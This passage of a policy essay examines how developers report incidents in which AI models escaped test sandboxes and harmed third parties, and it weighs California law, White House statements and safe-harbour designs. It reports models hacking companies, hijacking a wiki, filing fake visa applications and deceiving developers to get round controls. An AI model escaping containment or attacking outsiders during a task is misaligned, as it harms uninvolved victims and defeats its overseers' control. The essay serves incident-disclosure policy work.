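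On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy on reporting misbehaviour by its models. The policy puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying public disclosure is sensible, because announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could invite other attackers, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

All of these incidents eventually became public, so they may be a misleading sample. Reuters reports that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until the news agency revealed it. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, suspects that other leading developers have had incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). He may well be right, but we can't estimate the number of such incidents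 from his suspicion.

### Laws that require a report

California requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

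Arnold and Llerena (2026) are more cautious in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluding that the Hugging Face breach arguably, but not certainly, fell outside the law. They explain that the law has four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Laws in New York and Illinois define "incident" identically.

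Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether its models would deceive it, so the exclusion for evaluations may not apply. It is harder to say whether a break-in with limited losses and no injuries showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would need a report to answer that question, so it is odd to ask it before one exists.

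Even a report under these laws would do little to help an outsider, because it goes to the state and has to include little more than a date and a short summary. Some state laws also limit what officials can share about models that companies use internally. KQED points out that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach. So Hugging Face could have been required to notify people about a break-in, while OpenAI had no clear duty to notify Hugging Face.

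Reporting duties can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments, regular reports instead of one for each assessment, and letting companies combine and anonymise some findings. In urgent cases, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. This would suit test escapes, since a victim needs a warning well before an investigation is finished.

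The federal government's statements went further in October. After Anthropic disclosed another breach, the White House's new AI task force said on 9 October that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", according to Eastland. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone concerned, including the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

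The task force did not specify any penalties or say how it would check compliance, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also notes. In the $10 million example, the task force has told the tester to report and pay everything, but the tester still has to guess the penalty for staying silent. If the tester expects none, silence is still $6 million cheaper. A public threat from the White House surely influences companies that want government contracts, but it is a weak basis for a rule that also has to work for contractors and universities.

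A definite deadline is not enough to ensure prompt disclosure either. South Korea generally requires companies to report a serious leak of personal data within 72 hours. Anthropic learned on 10 October that an outsider had gained unauthorized access to data from its business service and reported the leak to the Korean regulator 21 days later, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*. Business customers heard a week after that. The regulator has opened an investigation and has not yet found a violation. This was an ordinary data breach, not a test escape. The maximum fine for late reporting is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which gives a company of Anthropic's size little reason to hurry.

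### Who should pay for the reward

A safe harbour is legal protection for someone who meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. It can protect a tester from penalties or from having to compensate the victim, which are very different protections.

Suppose a tester responsible for an escape must pay a $15 million fine as well as $10 million in compensation to the victim. If the fine applies whether or not the tester reports the escape, reporting costs $25 million and hiding costs $10 million on average, so the tester hides it. If the law waives the fine for testers that report promptly, reporting costs only $10 million. This is another form of the first repair. The victim is fully compensated, and the state gives up a fine it might never have collected.

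Officials therefore have reason to be careful about how they punish a tester that came forward. California is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI over a breach that the company disclosed itself. In the state's defense, it also alleges that OpenAI never publicly disclosed most of its losses of control. But if the courts don't distinguish between the incidents that OpenAI reported and those it didn't, the next company may report fewer.

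A safe harbour from compensation would limit the victim's claim to $4 million if the tester reported. The victim would bear the other $6 million of the loss to give the tester a reason to report. This can be defended because a victim has only a 40% chance of receiving $10 million if the tester hides the harm, which is worth $4 million on average. A certain $4 million and an early warning may be better than that.

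But the argument treats the tester's willingness to hide as fixed, and has the victim pay for disclosure by accepting less compensation. A penalty for concealment would deal with the same problem at the tester's expense. A victim that had already traced the attack would also be worse off, because its claim would fall from $10 million to $4 million after an email that told it nothing new. And the tester would pay only $4 million per escape, too little to make the extra containment worth buying.

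An early version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer with a certificate from an approved private body some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators later amended the bill, and it is unclear how much of that protection, if any, the signed version keeps. Such protection would do little to encourage disclosure, because a developer earns the certificate before an accident and could keep it while hiding one. It would also come largely at the victim's expense. A better condition would remove any protection from a tester that conceals an escape.

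Victims could reasonably give up some of the money they might claim. A fully compensated victim has no strong claim to punitive damages, so a law could waive those for testers that report promptly. Victims may also accept less than they are owed in return for quick payment, as patients sometimes do, provided they have seen the records first and are free to refuse. For very small losses, such as ten minutes spent replacing an access token, a prompt warning may be worth more than compensation.

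Near misses are easier to handle because nobody has lost anything. The law could give reports of them generous protection and keep them confidential, as aviation does, without taking money from anyone. Once an outsider has suffered a serious loss, a fund should cover any discount the tester gets for reporting it. These discounts will mostly go to small contractors and researchers, since a large developer can afford both the compensation and a penalty for hiding the incident.

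To qualify for protection from penalties, a tester might have to search its logs after every dangerous test, tell the victim within three days of finding an escape, and hand over the records needed to repair the damage. Anthropic would have met the three-day limit for two of the three companies in July, since it found the incidents on a Friday and contacted those two companies the following Monday. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have missed the limit by more than three weeks.
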